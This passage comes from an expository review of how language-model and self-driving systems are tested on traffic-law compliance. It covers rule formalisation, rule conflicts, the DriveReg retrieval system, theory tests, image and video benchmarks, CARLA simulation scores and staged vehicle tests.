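| What the car does | Result |
|---|---|
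| Slows to 10 km/h and rolls past while the lamps flash | Breaks the rule |
| Stops, waits three seconds and passes while the lamps flash | Breaks the rule |
| Stops and waits until the lamps go off | Obeys the rule |
| Slows, and drives on when the lamps go off before it reaches the bus | Obeys the rule |

The formula distinguishes between drives that have the same action label. It also reveals consequences of the wording that a reader might miss. For instance, a car that stops far back in a queue and then closes up to the car in front breaks the second condition. It also violates the statute if the statute is read literally, although an officer probably wouldn't write a ticket for it.

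This precision requires a record of the car's position and speed at each moment. A text item has no such record, so the formula can only score drives on a road or in a simulator.

The method works less well for open-ended terms. Chapter 89 of Massachusetts law requires a driver who passes another vehicle to keep "a safe distance" to its left and not to move back until "safely clear". A program can't check either phrase until somebody supplies a number. If the test writer picks one metre, a car that leaves 99 centimetres fails and one that leaves 101 passes, whether at 20 km/h or 100 km/h. A better formula might increase the distance with speed, but the test writer would have to invent that relationship too.

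The words "immediately" and "as far as possible" in the ambulance rule raise the same difficulty. Extended versions of temporal logic can express a deadline, such as reaching the curb within five seconds, but someone has to choose the number of seconds. Cai and colleagues grant that these methods are rigorous but argue for using a language model partly because, they say, the methods often handle the ambiguity of real traffic rules and regional differences poorly. A language model also has to judge what counts as a safe distance, and it may do so differently from one item to the next, whereas anyone can read the number in a formula and object to it.

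### When rules conflict

Yes/no labels also fail when two binding rules conflict. Every action then breaks one of the rules, so every compliance label is 0 and A* is empty again.

Sometimes the law specifies the correct action, and a labeler only has to find the right section. Under the emergency-vehicle section published by the Massachusetts General Court, for example, an ambulance must follow the school-bus rule despite its exemptions from speed limits and traffic signals.

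Where the law doesn't determine the correct action, the labeler needs a ranking from another source. Ma and colleagues devoted one level of their test to such cases. They count two rules as conflicting if one requires an action and the other forbids it. Speed limits conflict if no speed satisfies both, as with a minimum of 110 km/h on an expressway and a maximum of 30 km/h in thick fog. The correct answer then follows a fixed order of priority. Pedestrian safety comes first, then making way for emergency vehicles, instructions from people directing traffic, traffic lights, signs, road markings, right of way between vehicles, defensive driving and, last, exceptions for emergencies.

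A fixed order makes the answers consistent and resolves some cases that the Massachusetts sections leave open. If a car is first in line at a red light with an ambulance directly behind it, the car should edge over the stop line, because the order ranks emergency vehicles above traffic lights. But the order can also contradict local law. When a police officer waves a car past a school bus with flashing lamps, the order requires the car to stay if the bus rule counts as pedestrian safety, which ranks above the officer's signals. The Massachusetts statute expressly lets the officer override the bus rule. Ma and colleagues base their order on two Chinese legal texts, although their questions cover five countries.

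Language models did badly on these conflicts. GPT-5 Pro, the best of the 14 models that Ma and colleagues tested, answered 87% of the single-rule questions correctly but only 44% of the conflict questions, where guessing would give 25%. Replacing the images with written descriptions raised the conflict score only to 47%, so trouble reading the images explains little of the gap. The human drivers' score of 98% is evidence against blaming the rigid order in the answer key. GPT-5 Pro dates from 2025, and newer models may well do better.

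GPT-5 Pro also helped approve the answers that it later failed to give. Approving them was easier because the checkers had the underlying rules and the proposed answer.

A researcher can also avoid declaring any action correct. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) collected several ways of driving through each of 92 scenarios and asked multiple annotators which of two drives they preferred. The researchers used these preferences to test a rulebook, a set of driving rules ranked by priority. ScenicRules, a 2026 benchmark, likewise specifies several objectives for a drive instead of a single right answer.

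The simplest way to use a ranking is to compare two drives on the highest-ranked rule where they differ. Suppose a broken-down van blocks the lane, a solid line runs down the middle of the road, and the ranking is to avoid collisions, then to avoid crossing the line, then to make progress. If the other lane is clear, neither waiting nor driving round the van causes a collision, so waiting ranks higher because the car doesn't cross the line, and this stays true for as long as the van is there. Swapping the last two rules lets the car pass the van, but also lets it cross the line to overtake anyone driving a little slowly. A workable ranking therefore also needs limits, such as how long the car must wait before it may cross the line.

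### When breaking a rule is safer

Under the UCLA scheme, an illegal action never counts as safe, so breaking the law can't be the right answer to any item in the suite. But breaking the law is sometimes the safest choice. If a truck is reversing towards a car waiting at a red light, the safest move may be to cross the stop line.

Suryana and colleagues showed 18 experts a video in which an automated car comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing, the opposite lane is empty, and the passenger has an important meeting. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about strict legal compliance, and the framework developed from their interviews allows limited departures from the rules for a good reason. The researchers recruited the experts through their own networks and by referral, and 12 of the 18 were academics. Their answers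 show that informed people find rule-breaking defensible here, but don't establish that the public or a court would agree.

In Massachusetts, the car might not be breaking the law. Under the passage of Chapter 89 reprinted by the Commonwealth, a driver who can't pass a vulnerable road user at a safe distance within the lane is to use the adjacent lane when it is safe, "crossing the centerline if necessary". A system would call the manoeuvre illegal if it retrieved only a rule about double yellow lines, but could call it lawful if it found this passage.

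Whether overtaking the cyclist is safe depends on whether the road is clear far enough ahead. Suppose the car is doing 50 km/h and the cyclist 25, and the car needs to gain 20 metres to get from a safe gap behind to a safe gap in front. This takes about 2.9 seconds, in which the car covers 40 metres. An oncoming car at the same speed would cover another 40, so the car needs at least 80 metres of empty road, plus a margin. The experts were told that the opposite lane is "currently empty" but not how far ahead the car can see. A suite that used this scenario would have to add that distance before anyone could label overtaking as safe.

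## What the published scenario sets report

Cai and colleagues wrote their 30 scenarios to test their own system, which looks up traffic rules before it judges an action. They also gave the scenarios to GPT-4o without the rules. The difference between the two results is more informative than the full system's score of 100%.

### How the UCLA system reaches a decision

On the road, GPT-4o first describes the general layout of the scene, then the signs, road users and lane markings that matter for the intended manoeuvre. It condenses this description into a short search query.

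The program then searches the legal documents, first by paragraph and then by sentence. An OpenAI embedding model compares each paragraph *p* with the query *q*, and the closest paragraphs go through if

similarity(*q*, *p*) ≥ 0.28

A second, smaller embedding model picks the best five sentences from these paragraphs. This helps because a paragraph in a driver's manual can contain several rules, only one of which matters. But it can also separate a rule from its exception. If one sentence gives the duty to stop for a school bus and the next gives the divided-road exemption, the model has to pick both. Some rules appear only in the manual's drawings, so the researchers converted these to text labels and attached the labels to the relevant paragraphs.

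GPT-4o then discards any retrieved sentence that does not apply, labels each candidate action for compliance and safety, and writes a short explanation citing the rules it used.

In *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues describe an earlier system, LLaDA, that also consulted the local driver's handbook but searched it by keyword. GPT-4 picked one or two key phrases from the driver's plan and from a description of anything unexpected, such as another driver honking. A program collected every handbook paragraph containing those phrases, and GPT-4 revised the plan to fit those paragraphs. This method can miss relevant paragraphs, because a search for "honk" won't find one that mentions only sounding the horn.

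LLaDA's measured benefits were small. Li and colleagues took a planning program trained on driving in Singapore and tested it in Boston. With LLaDA's advice, the average distance between the planned path and a human driver's path fell from 0.63 to 0.62 metres, and the collision rate fell from 0.58% to 0.56%. They also asked 24 people to rate LLaDA's instructions in eight situations. In about 83% of answers, people rated the instruction very or extremely helpful, but in only 70% did they judge that it strictly followed local law.

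### The first 30 scenarios

With the retrieved rules, the UCLA system made the right decision in all 30 scenarios and labeled all 76 scenario-action pairs correctly. GPT-4o alone got 76% of the decisions (about 23) and 82% of the pairs (about 62) right, so adding the rules fixed roughly seven decisions and 14 pairs. These counts depend on the answer key, including its disputed T-intersection label.

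Cai and colleagues print seven of the pairs, and GPT-4o on its own got five of them wrong according to the key. In two cases it was too strict, rejecting a left turn on red between one-way streets and passing a school bus on a divided road, both of which the key marks as legal and safe. In the other three, it called an action legal but unsafe when the key marks it as illegal and unsafe. These three errors would not change the car's behaviour, since the system rejects unsafe actions anyway.

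None of the five printed errors would have led the car to do something dangerous. At worst, it would have waited when it could have gone, which can itself cause trouble in traffic. The paper prints only a selection of seven pairs, though, and the errors it leaves out may be of a different kind.

The researchers also tested the system on camera images from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. They picked 35 samples in which traffic rules clearly limited what the car could do, avoiding near-duplicates, and the system got 32 right (91%). Because they picked the samples by hand, 91% is not an estimate of how often the system would be right on an ordinary trip.

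Finally, Cai and colleagues ran the system in a car on the UCLA campus with California's rules loaded. A human drove while the system made its own decisions without controlling the car. The researchers describe its performance as strong and show two correct decisions, one at a crosswalk with pedestrians and one at a "No Turn on Red" sign. They don't report how many decisions it made or how many were wrong, so the run is better evidence about speed than about accuracy.

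A decision with a full explanation took 2 seconds on average, and one with only labels and rule numbers took 0.67 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in 2 seconds and 9 metres in 0.67 seconds. Both times include the search and the judgement but apparently not GPT-4o's initial description of the images. Decisions with a full explanation are already too slow for the rate of one per second that the researchers consider sufficient.

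### DriveReg's 500 scenarios

For the larger DriveReg suite, Cai and colleagues report the share of actions with the correct compliance label and the share with the correct safety label, rather than a count of correct decisions. These shares can be higher than the share of scenarios in which every action is labeled correctly. For example, if a scenario has three candidate actions and errors are independent, 94% accuracy per action means that all three labels are right in only 83% of scenarios.

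The table shows the results for the 360 written scenarios, averaged over Boston, Los Angeles and Singapore. In each cell, the first number is the model's score without the rules and the second is its score with them.

| Model | Normal: compliance | Normal: safety | Hard: compliance | Hard: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.87 → 0.92 | 0.90 → 0.92 | 0.82 → 0.92 | 0.84 → 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.92 → 0.93 | 0.93 → 0.95 | 0.85 → 0.96 | 0.86 → 0.90 |
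| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.90 → 0.91 | 0.93 → 0.94 | 0.81 → 0.93 | 0.86 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.93 → 0.94 | 0.92 → 0.95 | 0.88 → 0.95 | 0.85 → 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.94 → 0.97 | 0.86 → 0.95 | 0.88 → 0.90 |
| Full DriveReg system | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The rules helped mainly with legality in the hard scenarios, where they raised the five models' compliance scores by about ten points on average. Everywhere else the average gain was about two points. A likely reason is that the hard scenarios include rules specific to one region, which a model is less likely to know. In Boston, for example, drivers must keep to the right lane unless they are passing or preparing to turn left.

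The full system also uses GPT-4o, with step-by-step reasoning instructions and a few worked examples added. On hard compliance, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.86 to 0.95 with the rules and to 0.99 with the added instructions. On hard safety, the rules added two points and the instructions four. Looking up the law therefore accounts for most of the improvement in compliance, but not in safety.

Oddly, the full system scored slightly higher on compliance in the hard scenarios than in the normal ones. With 20 hard scenarios per city, a one-point difference means little, but the hard scenarios evidently weren't harder for a system that had the rules. In DriveCombo, models did worse as rules combined and conflicted, but Ma and colleagues gave them mostly images and no retrieved rules. DriveReg's hard scenarios may be hard mainly because the rules are obscure, a difficulty that retrieval removes.

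Scores were lower on the 140 real scenes, where the system had to work from camera images.

| City | Compliance: GPT-4o alone | Compliance: DriveReg | Safety: GPT-4o alone | Safety: DriveReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Los Angeles | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Singapore | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

Again, the rules helped more with legality than with safety. Cai and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o has learned general habits, such as avoiding pedestrians and keeping its distance, better than it has learned the exact law. They trace some of the remaining errors to perception, which retrieving the right rule does not correct. For example, the system mistook a solid lane marking for a broken one.

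For the Boston scenes, the system's decision was also scored, by picking one action at random from those it approved. The chosen action was legal 98% of the time and safe 97% of the time, both higher than the label scores for the same city. A system can mislabel one action and still choose another that is legal and safe. Agent-Driver, an earlier language-model driving system, scored 91% for legality and 86% for safety on this test.

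### Finding the right rule

Cai and colleagues tested the search separately on Boston's 20 hard scenarios. A search counted as correct only if its five results included every rule in the answer key. Their method succeeded on all 20. BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight, succeeded on 12. LLaDA's keyword search succeeded on 11, and a method that estimates how likely each passage is to produce the query's words on 10.

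All three competitors depend on matching words, so the test supports searching by meaning. It doesn't show whether the second, sentence-level stage improves the results, because no competitor used embeddings with only one stage.

Jian and colleagues had much less success with ordinary embedding search on Chinese traffic law. They attribute this to a gap between concrete scene descriptions and the abstract wording of legal texts. The documents, languages and tasks differ, so the two results don't contradict each other. The UCLA scenarios may also have been easier to match because the people who wrote them had just read the rules.

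### An open-book exam written from the book

Cai and colleagues wrote their scenarios from the same documents that their system searches, so every scenario is based on material the system can look up during the test.

A self-driving car can reasonably be tested with the traffic rules at hand, since it can carry the traffic code of every state. But when test items come from the same documents the car can consult, those documents almost certainly contain the answers, and gaps in them can go unnoticed. The first UCLA collection lacked the school-bus statute, but this did no harm because the school-bus item came from the manual. An item about a bus whose stop arm has folded back while its lights still flash could have exposed the gap, because the older manual and the statute differ on that case.

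Shared wording also makes the test easier. Someone who has just read the phrase "divided road" in the manual is likely to use it in the scenario, and the search can then easily find the matching passage. A simple check would be to show photographs of the same situations to people who have not read the manual and to use their descriptions as the queries.

The difference between a model's scores with and without the rules is more reliable than the absolute scores. The model and the scenarios stay the same, so the difference shows how much the model gains from being given the right rule. It also shows that the model can apply an unfamiliar rule. The size of the gain still depends on the scenario writer's choices, as the gap between DriveReg's normal and hard scenarios shows. A suite full of obscure local rules will make retrieval look more valuable.

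The comparison also can't show what happens when the search returns the wrong rule. In *GeoDrive-Bench*, Ma, Xiao and Jiang (2026) tested this with 5,053 multiple-choice questions about street scenes from six countries. They started with about 17,000 candidates and swapped in other countries' rules to filter out those that did not depend on local law. The nine models had to work out the country from clues such as signs and number plates.

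Giving a model the relevant rule recovered much of the accuracy it had lost by not knowing local law. But accuracy dropped sharply when the rule came from another country or appeared within a long document covering several countries. Ma, Xiao and Jiang conclude that the models accept a supplied rule as authoritative without checking it against the scene. In a system like DriveReg, a retrieval error could therefore be worse than retrieving nothing.

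The models in both UCLA papers date from 2024 and early 2025, and no one appears to have published a rerun of either suite with newer ones. A newer model may well have learned more Massachusetts law in training, which would raise its score without the rules and shrink the gain from supplying them. The ten-point improvement on hard scenarios may therefore apply only to that generation of models.

### Language models take the driving theory test

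Other researchers have given language models tests closer to a learner driver's exam. *Methodology and Benchmark for Automated Driving Theory Test of Large Language Models* (Pei, Wu and colleagues) follows the British test, which has multiple-choice questions and video clips of developing hazards. *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar) presents DriveQA, a set built from the handbooks of all 50 US states and Washington, DC. *Can LVLMs Obtain a Driver's License?* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of more than a million entries from 15 countries in nine languages.

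GPT-4o scored highest among the untuned models in all three studies, at least on the questions with images and in the overall results.

| Test | Size | Source of questions | GPT-4o on theory questions | GPT-4o on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pei and colleagues | 617 text questions, 109 with images, 54 video clips | British practice material | 96.6% | 79.8% |
| Wei and colleagues | 26,143 text questions, plus simulated images | GPT-4o, working from 51 handbooks | 92.0%, with retrieval | 75.3%, signs and intersections |
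| Lu and colleagues | 1,016,956 entries | Driving tests, handbooks and simulated roads | 53%, multiple choice | 87%, multiple choice on signs |

The British pass mark for multiple choice is 86%. Pei and colleagues averaged the text and image scores, so GPT-4o passed with 88.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet narrowly failed with 85.2%. This average gives the 109 image questions as much weight as the 617 text questions. If every question counts equally, GPT-4o scores 94% and Claude 91%, and both pass. On two official 50-question papers, GPT-4o scored 98% and 96%.

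A high score may partly reflect memorization, because both models could have been trained on some of this material. The British practice questions are public, and Wei and colleagues note that training data from the open web may include driver handbooks and tests. The UCLA researchers wrote their scenarios for the study, so those are less likely to have been in the training data.

The million entries from Lu and colleagues contain far fewer than a million separate questions, because only 84% are test questions and the researchers used GPT-4o to produce three reworded versions of the originals. GPT-4o answered 53% of the multiple-choice theory questions correctly, far below its British score. Its score may be lower because the questions cover trucks, buses and motorcycles as well as cars, because many are not in English, or because some require several correct answers, with no partial credit.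 Most of the 15 models did better on traffic signs than on laws and driving technique.

Questions about numerical limits were another weak point. *DriveQA* (2025), the preprint of the American study, reports that with handbook passages and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o correctly answered 97% of the text questions on right of way and lane choice at intersections, but only 77% of those on speed and distance limits. Its overall text score fell from 92% to 79% on a subset of 1,249 difficult questions.

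Retrieval also raised the scores of the five smaller models in that study by 4 to 15 points. As in the UCLA suites, the questions came from the same handbooks that the system searched.

### Where the theory scores stop

GPT-4o's 97% on intersections came from written questions. When Wei and colleagues showed it simulated pictures of cars at an intersection and asked which should go first, it got only 51% to 60% right, depending on the layout and camera angle, where guessing would give 25%. The two sets of questions differ, so the gap may not be due to vision alone, but GPT-4o clearly applied what it knew about right of way much less well to pictures than to text. On pictures of single signs it got about 94% right, but this fell to 79% when the wrong answers were signs of the same category.

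By contrast, *GeoDrive-Bench* attributes most mistakes to missing local knowledge rather than to misreading the image. This difference is partly due to the test designs. Ma, Xiao and Jiang chose questions whose answers vary by country, so ignorance of local law was more likely to cause mistakes.

The British hazard test produced the most lopsided result. Human candidates watch video clips and click when a hazard starts to develop, such as a pedestrian about to cross, and earlier clicks earn more points. Pei and colleagues cut the clips into still frames 0.2 seconds apart and asked GPT-4o whether each showed a hazard. It flagged 270 of the 272 hazardous frames, but also 1,139 of the 1,223 safe ones (93%). In one example, it recommended slowing down for a pedestrian standing on the sidewalk.

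Whether GPT-4o fails depends on how closely its alarms must match the hazard in time. When the researchers required an overlap of only 20%, it earned every available point because it sounded the alarm almost constantly, though a car that braked at every one of those alarms would be nearly undrivable. At 50% it earned about half the points, below the British pass mark of 44 out of 75. GPT-4o made similar errors in the first UCLA study, where it tended to call acceptable actions unsafe.

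Some evidence suggests that learning driving theory helps with driving. Wei and colleagues trained two models on DriveQA and then had them plan paths through nuScenes recordings. The average distance from the human driver's path fell from 3.06 to 2.71 metres for one model and from 2.98 to 2.91 metres for the other. But the same training made the first model worse at choosing the right action in street scenes from a separate dataset, unless it also trained on that dataset.

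Distance from a human's path is also a poor measure of lawful driving, since a car can stay within a metre of that path and still roll over a stop line. *TrafficSignBench* (2026), which tests in simulation whether driving software obeys traffic signs, similarly criticises existing benchmarks because planners that score well on them can still break basic traffic rules.

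## From a written question to a moving vehicle

When an ambulance with its lights and siren on comes up behind a car on a city street in Massachusetts, the car must move to the right-hand curb and stay stopped until the ambulance has passed. Researchers can test how a self-driving system handles this situation with a written question, a photograph, a video, a simulator or a real vehicle. Each format requires the system to do more of the work than the one before.

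| Format | What the system receives | What it has to work out | Failures that can appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | A sentence stating that an ambulance with its siren on is behind the car | Which rule applies, and which action obeys it | Not knowing the rule, or misapplying it |
| Still image | One moment from one or more cameras | Also whether there is an ambulance, and whether its lights are on | Missing the ambulance, or mistaking it for a van |
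| Recorded video | Several seconds of images that the system cannot influence | Also whether the ambulance is approaching, and how fast | Late reactions and false alarms |
| Closed-loop simulation | Simulated sensor data that change with the car's actions | Also where to pull over, when, and for how long | Blocking the ambulance, hitting another car, moving off too early |
| Physical test | Data from real sensors on a track or road | The same, with real brakes and a real clock | Also glare, dirty lenses, slow computers and faulty hardware |

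### What the text gives away

Whoever writes the question has already done most of the observing. In a question about an ambulance, the writer has detected the vehicle, recognised it as an ambulance, checked whether its lights and siren are on, and left out the parked vans and shop signs that don't affect the answer. The system only has to match the facts it is given to a rule.

In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Decision Making in Autonomous Driving*, Tanahashi, Inoue and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 direct a real car in this way on private ground. A person told the car which of three coloured cones to drive to, and GPT-4 received the cones' colours and positions as text. If a traffic officer signalled the car to stop, a separate recognition program detected the gesture and added a "stop" rule to GPT-4's instructions. The car then stopped, even when the person had told it to continue.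 GPT-4 correctly put the stop rule ahead of the person's instruction, but it did not have to interpret the officer's gesture itself.

Some questions are hard even when they are posed in text. GPT-4 scored 90% for following rules on 20 written questions modelled on the cone experiment, but 64% on 50 highway questions that combined a traffic rule with the positions and speeds of other cars.

A written label can also affect a model's choice more than it should. In *Probing Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Bao, Zhao and Li (2026) described a car behind a cyclist in 1,500 variations and asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 to choose between overtaking, edging closer and staying back. The models were more likely to choose overtaking when an emergency vehicle was behind the car, and their explanations often mentioned clearing the lane. The descriptions did not mention lights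 or a siren, and adding them in a preliminary test made no material difference.

The law requires drivers to yield to an ambulance only when it is using its lights and siren, so an ambulance driving back to its station without them is ordinary traffic. The models apparently reacted to the type of vehicle and not to these signals. They also had no option to pull over. Bao and colleagues were studying driving style, so their test had no correct answers, and they note that choices made from text are not driving behaviour.

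### Answers that survive a black image

With a photograph, the system has to find the ambulance itself. But a single frame can capture a flashing light at a moment when it is off, and a forward-facing camera can't show an ambulance behind the car. A correct answer also doesn't prove that the system used the picture.

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) tested whether vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images, rely on the pictures when answering questions about driving scenes. The study used 1,261 questions and replaced the pictures with black rectangles. GPT-4o kept about 95% of its original score. The suggested explanation is that the models default to the most common answer, such as "going ahead". A program that always gave this answer would score well on a set of mostly ordinary scenes but would fail to yield to ambulances.

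How much a model needs the picture depends on the questions. In *GeoDrive-Bench*, Ma and colleagues worded their questions so that the text alone would not reveal the answer, and chose wrong options that would be right in another country. Three of the stronger models lost 11 to 17 points when the image was missing. Blurring the image lowered their scores by only 1 to 4 points, so they evidently needed the general layout of the scene more than its fine detail.

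*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also found that damaged images changed the accuracy of most models only slightly, but that the models' stated confidence did not reliably indicate whether the image supported their answer. This is a problem because a car with a dirty lens needs to detect when its camera images are no longer good enough for driving.

A model can give good driving advice even when it describes the scene poorly. *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used photographs of unusual road scenes and had a language model grade the answers. GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 62.6 for its driving suggestions but only 46.5 for describing what was on the road. The grading criteria differed, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. Suggestions earned marks for being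 reasonable, relevant and detailed, and advice such as "slow down and stay alert" is reasonable in almost any scene.

A test designer can easily check for this by asking about two photographs of the same street, one with the ambulance and one without, and giving credit only if the system answers correctly for both.

### Three ways to read a traffic light

Researchers can also vary how a system gets from the camera image to a decision. Wang (2026) compared three methods on traffic lights in a study for Louisiana's transport department, *Towards Efficient and Robust Embodied Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving*. Each method had to answer "stop" for red, "go" for green and "caution" for yellow.

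In the first method, GPT-4o received the whole image. In the second, a detection program found the traffic light and passed only that part of the image to GPT-4o. The third used the same detector, but a small classifier then identified the colour and a fixed rule converted the colour into an action. The detector was trained on 323 images, all from Town10HD, a town in the open-source driving simulator CARLA.

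Wang tested the methods on six sets of 40 images. Three sets came from CARLA towns, two from real streets, and one from an indoor testbed where a small robot faced a toy traffic light. The table shows the number of correct decisions.

| Images | GPT-4o alone | Detector and GPT-4o | Detector, classifier and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real US streets | 38 | 37 | 32 |
| Real Chinese streets | 38 | 8 | 0 |
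| CARLA Town10HD | 17 | 28 | 40 |
| CARLA Town01 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| CARLA Town04 | 25 | 7 | 6 |
| Indoor testbed | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Total of 240 | 193 | 80 | 78 |

The third method got everything right in the town where its detector was trained, but nothing right in another town of the same simulator. GPT-4o did well on most sets but got fewer than half the images right in Town10HD.

Some of the zero scores look wrong. The detector apparently found no usable traffic light in Town01 or on the testbed, and both detector methods are supposed to answer "caution" when that happens. Each of these sets has 14 images of yellow lights, for which "caution" is correct, so both methods should have scored at least 14 on each. Adding these points would raise their totals to 108 and 106, still far behind GPT-4o. The comparison also underrates detectors in general, because a carmaker would train one on far more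 than 323 images from a single town.

GPT-4o took 3.27 seconds per image on average, and the third method took 0.07 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 45 metres while GPT-4o processes an image and 1 metre while the third method does. Wang considers the longer delay acceptable at traffic lights because cars usually stop there, but that reasoning applies only to a car that is already waiting, not to one that is 40 metres away when the light turns red. The study could not show the effect of the delay because neither the simulated car nor the robot acted on the decisions.

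### Video from an ambulance

Video adds movement, so a system can tell an approaching ambulance from a parked one. *SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated seven kinds of encounter between an emergency vehicle and other traffic, such as driving between two queues of cars or crossing a red light. Five vision-language models classified 105 videos as normal, a near miss or a collision.

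The most accurate model, Qwen3.5-9B, classified 70% of the 105 videos correctly but identified no near misses or collisions. A program that always answered "normal" would do equally well, since 74 of the videos were normal. Each of the five models got every video wrong in at least one of the three classes. All five were fairly small, and larger models may do better. The cameras were on the emergency vehicle, so the videos don't show what a driver who has to yield would see.

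Zhu and colleagues also tested programs that predict where vehicles will be over the next five seconds. The best program trained on recorded traffic was off by 1.88 metres on average, compared with 1.44 metres for simply assuming that every vehicle keeps its current speed and direction. The siren may not be the main reason for the larger error, because the programs had trained on other roads and the test used only one recorded episode per kind of encounter. Object detectors did worst in the episodes where cars moved aside for the ambulance. When a written test item mentions that cars are pulling over, the system doesn't have to detect the cars or predict that they will move aside.

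A recording continues in the same way whatever the system decides. If the system chooses to pull over in the third second, the fourth second still shows the car in its lane.

### Holding a stop and meeting a deadline

In a closed-loop simulator, the car's decisions affect what happens next. It may get stuck behind a parked van if it moves right too early, and it will force the ambulance to brake if it waits too long. Other drivers are also looking for space, so the gap the car chose may close.

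After stopping, the car has to stay stopped. A Waymo recall concerned cars that stopped for school buses and then drove on. A system that decides once a second, as the UCLA system does, makes 60 decisions in a one-minute stop. If each is right with probability *p* and the errors are independent, the chance of holding the stop for the full minute is *p*⁶⁰, which is 30% for *p* = 0.98 and 94% for *p* = 0.999. Real errors tend to come in runs, which makes the true chance higher, but a single correct "stop" is still weak evidence that the car will wait a full minute.

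*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) gives a similar example from CARLA. The study's driving system, BevAD, ran a red light in 19% of its unsuccessful runs. In one of them, it did so after the pedestrians had crossed, probably because it had learned to wait for the people and not for the light.

CARLA's public benchmark includes emergency vehicles. The main score for a route is the percentage completed multiplied by a penalty for each violation. Under *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, failing to yield to an emergency vehicle multiplies the score by 0.7, so a car that does this once but otherwise drives perfectly gets 70 out of 100. The newer formula in *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives almost the same score, 100/(1 + 0.4), or about 71.

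Many researchers use Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. The routes average about 150 metres, according to *CLEAR* (2026), and each contains one dangerous situation. In *SteerVLA* (2026), Gao, Tan and colleagues used Bench2Drive to test a system in which one vision-language model writes driving instructions and another turns them into a path. SteerVLA averaged 90.71 over all the routes, while SimLingo, the best earlier system in the comparison, averaged 85.94.

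On the five routes with an emergency vehicle, SteerVLA averaged 76 and SimLingo 70. CARLA multiplies a route's score by 0.7 when the car fails to yield, so these averages would be expected if SteerVLA yielded once in five attempts, SimLingo never did, and neither made any other mistake. A model can therefore score above 90 overall while almost never yielding to an emergency vehicle. A likely explanation for SteerVLA's result is that its only camera faces forward and cannot show a vehicle behind the car, whereas a written question would have included that information.

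BevAD learned to yield to an emergency vehicle approaching from behind on a highway, but only after its developers gave it more training data. They attribute earlier systems' failures to a lack of all-round cameras or too little training data. BevAD yields by merging into slower traffic, which clears the lane. The Massachusetts statute would also require it to pull to the right and stop, so a system can pass the CARLA scenario without complying with the statute.

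Simulators can also remove the time limit on decisions. SteerVLA needs 2.51 seconds for each decision but makes 20 decisions per simulated second, which is possible only if the simulation pauses while the model computes. On a real road, a car moving at 50 km/h would travel 35 metres while the model made one decision.

*LeAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this delay by letting a fast neural network do the ordinary driving. The system consults a language model only after the car has stopped and waited for a set time. On an older CARLA benchmark, the system completed 93% of the route distance and scored 71 points. This arrangement suits a blocked lane, where waiting a little longer does no harm. It would not help with an ambulance approaching from behind, because a car that keeps driving never triggers the language model.

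### From knowing to driving

A self-driving system can fail badly at even a simple rule in a simulator. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) tested LMDrive, a system that takes instructions in ordinary language, at an intersection with a yield sign. The researchers tried two speeds for the test car and varied the positions of the other vehicles. LMDrive got through safely in only four cases. In others, the test car and an arriving vehicle both entered the intersection and blocked each other, or one of them turned right when its route went straight, sometimes over the sidewalk. In three cases, the test car hit the arriving vehicle. The failures may have little to do with knowledge of the rule, since most language models could explain a yield sign, but the researchers didn't ask LMDrive to explain one.

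*DriveHierarchy* (2026) allows a more direct comparison because it tested the same 15 open-source models on both questions and driving. The 14,000 questions covered perceiving a scene, combining information across cameras and time, and predicting what would happen next. The driving test had 100 scenarios in CARLA, including pedestrians, merging and sudden braking. The models received images and a route, and had to produce the car's control signals themselves.

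Scores on the questions ranged from 38 to 54 out of 100, while driving scores ranged from 0.02 to 12.6. The size of this gap means little because the driving score multiplies separate terms for route completion, safety and efficiency, so a low value for any one of them lowers the whole score. Controlling a car directly is also an unusual task for a general-purpose model.

Models that answered questions better also tended to drive better. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, was 0.66 for perception questions, 0.60 for questions about combining information and 0.42 for prediction questions. The prediction questions, which ask a model to think ahead, most closely resemble a written driving scenario, but they were the poorest guide to driving. With only 15 models, their correlation could easily be due to chance.

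The researchers also trained one model, Qwen3-VL 8B, on the kinds of question it had answered worst. Its driving score rose from 0.90 to 8.02 without any practice at driving, which is good evidence that skills learned from questions can carry over to driving. Most of the added skills involved seeing and locating things, and none of the questions tested traffic law. GPT-4o did far better on the theory test when intersections were described in words than when they were shown in pictures, which also suggests that perception is a large part of the problem.

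### Staged tests with real vehicles

Tests with real vehicles are rarer, and in some of them the vehicle does less than it seems to. In the UCLA campus run, for example, a human did all the driving.

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a staged test in an empty parking lot. The researchers put a child-sized dummy on a wheeled board behind a parked vehicle and used a rope to pull it into the path of a Ford van with three forward-facing cameras. They gave the recordings to several driving models. The models never controlled the van, so the experiment tested them only on video.

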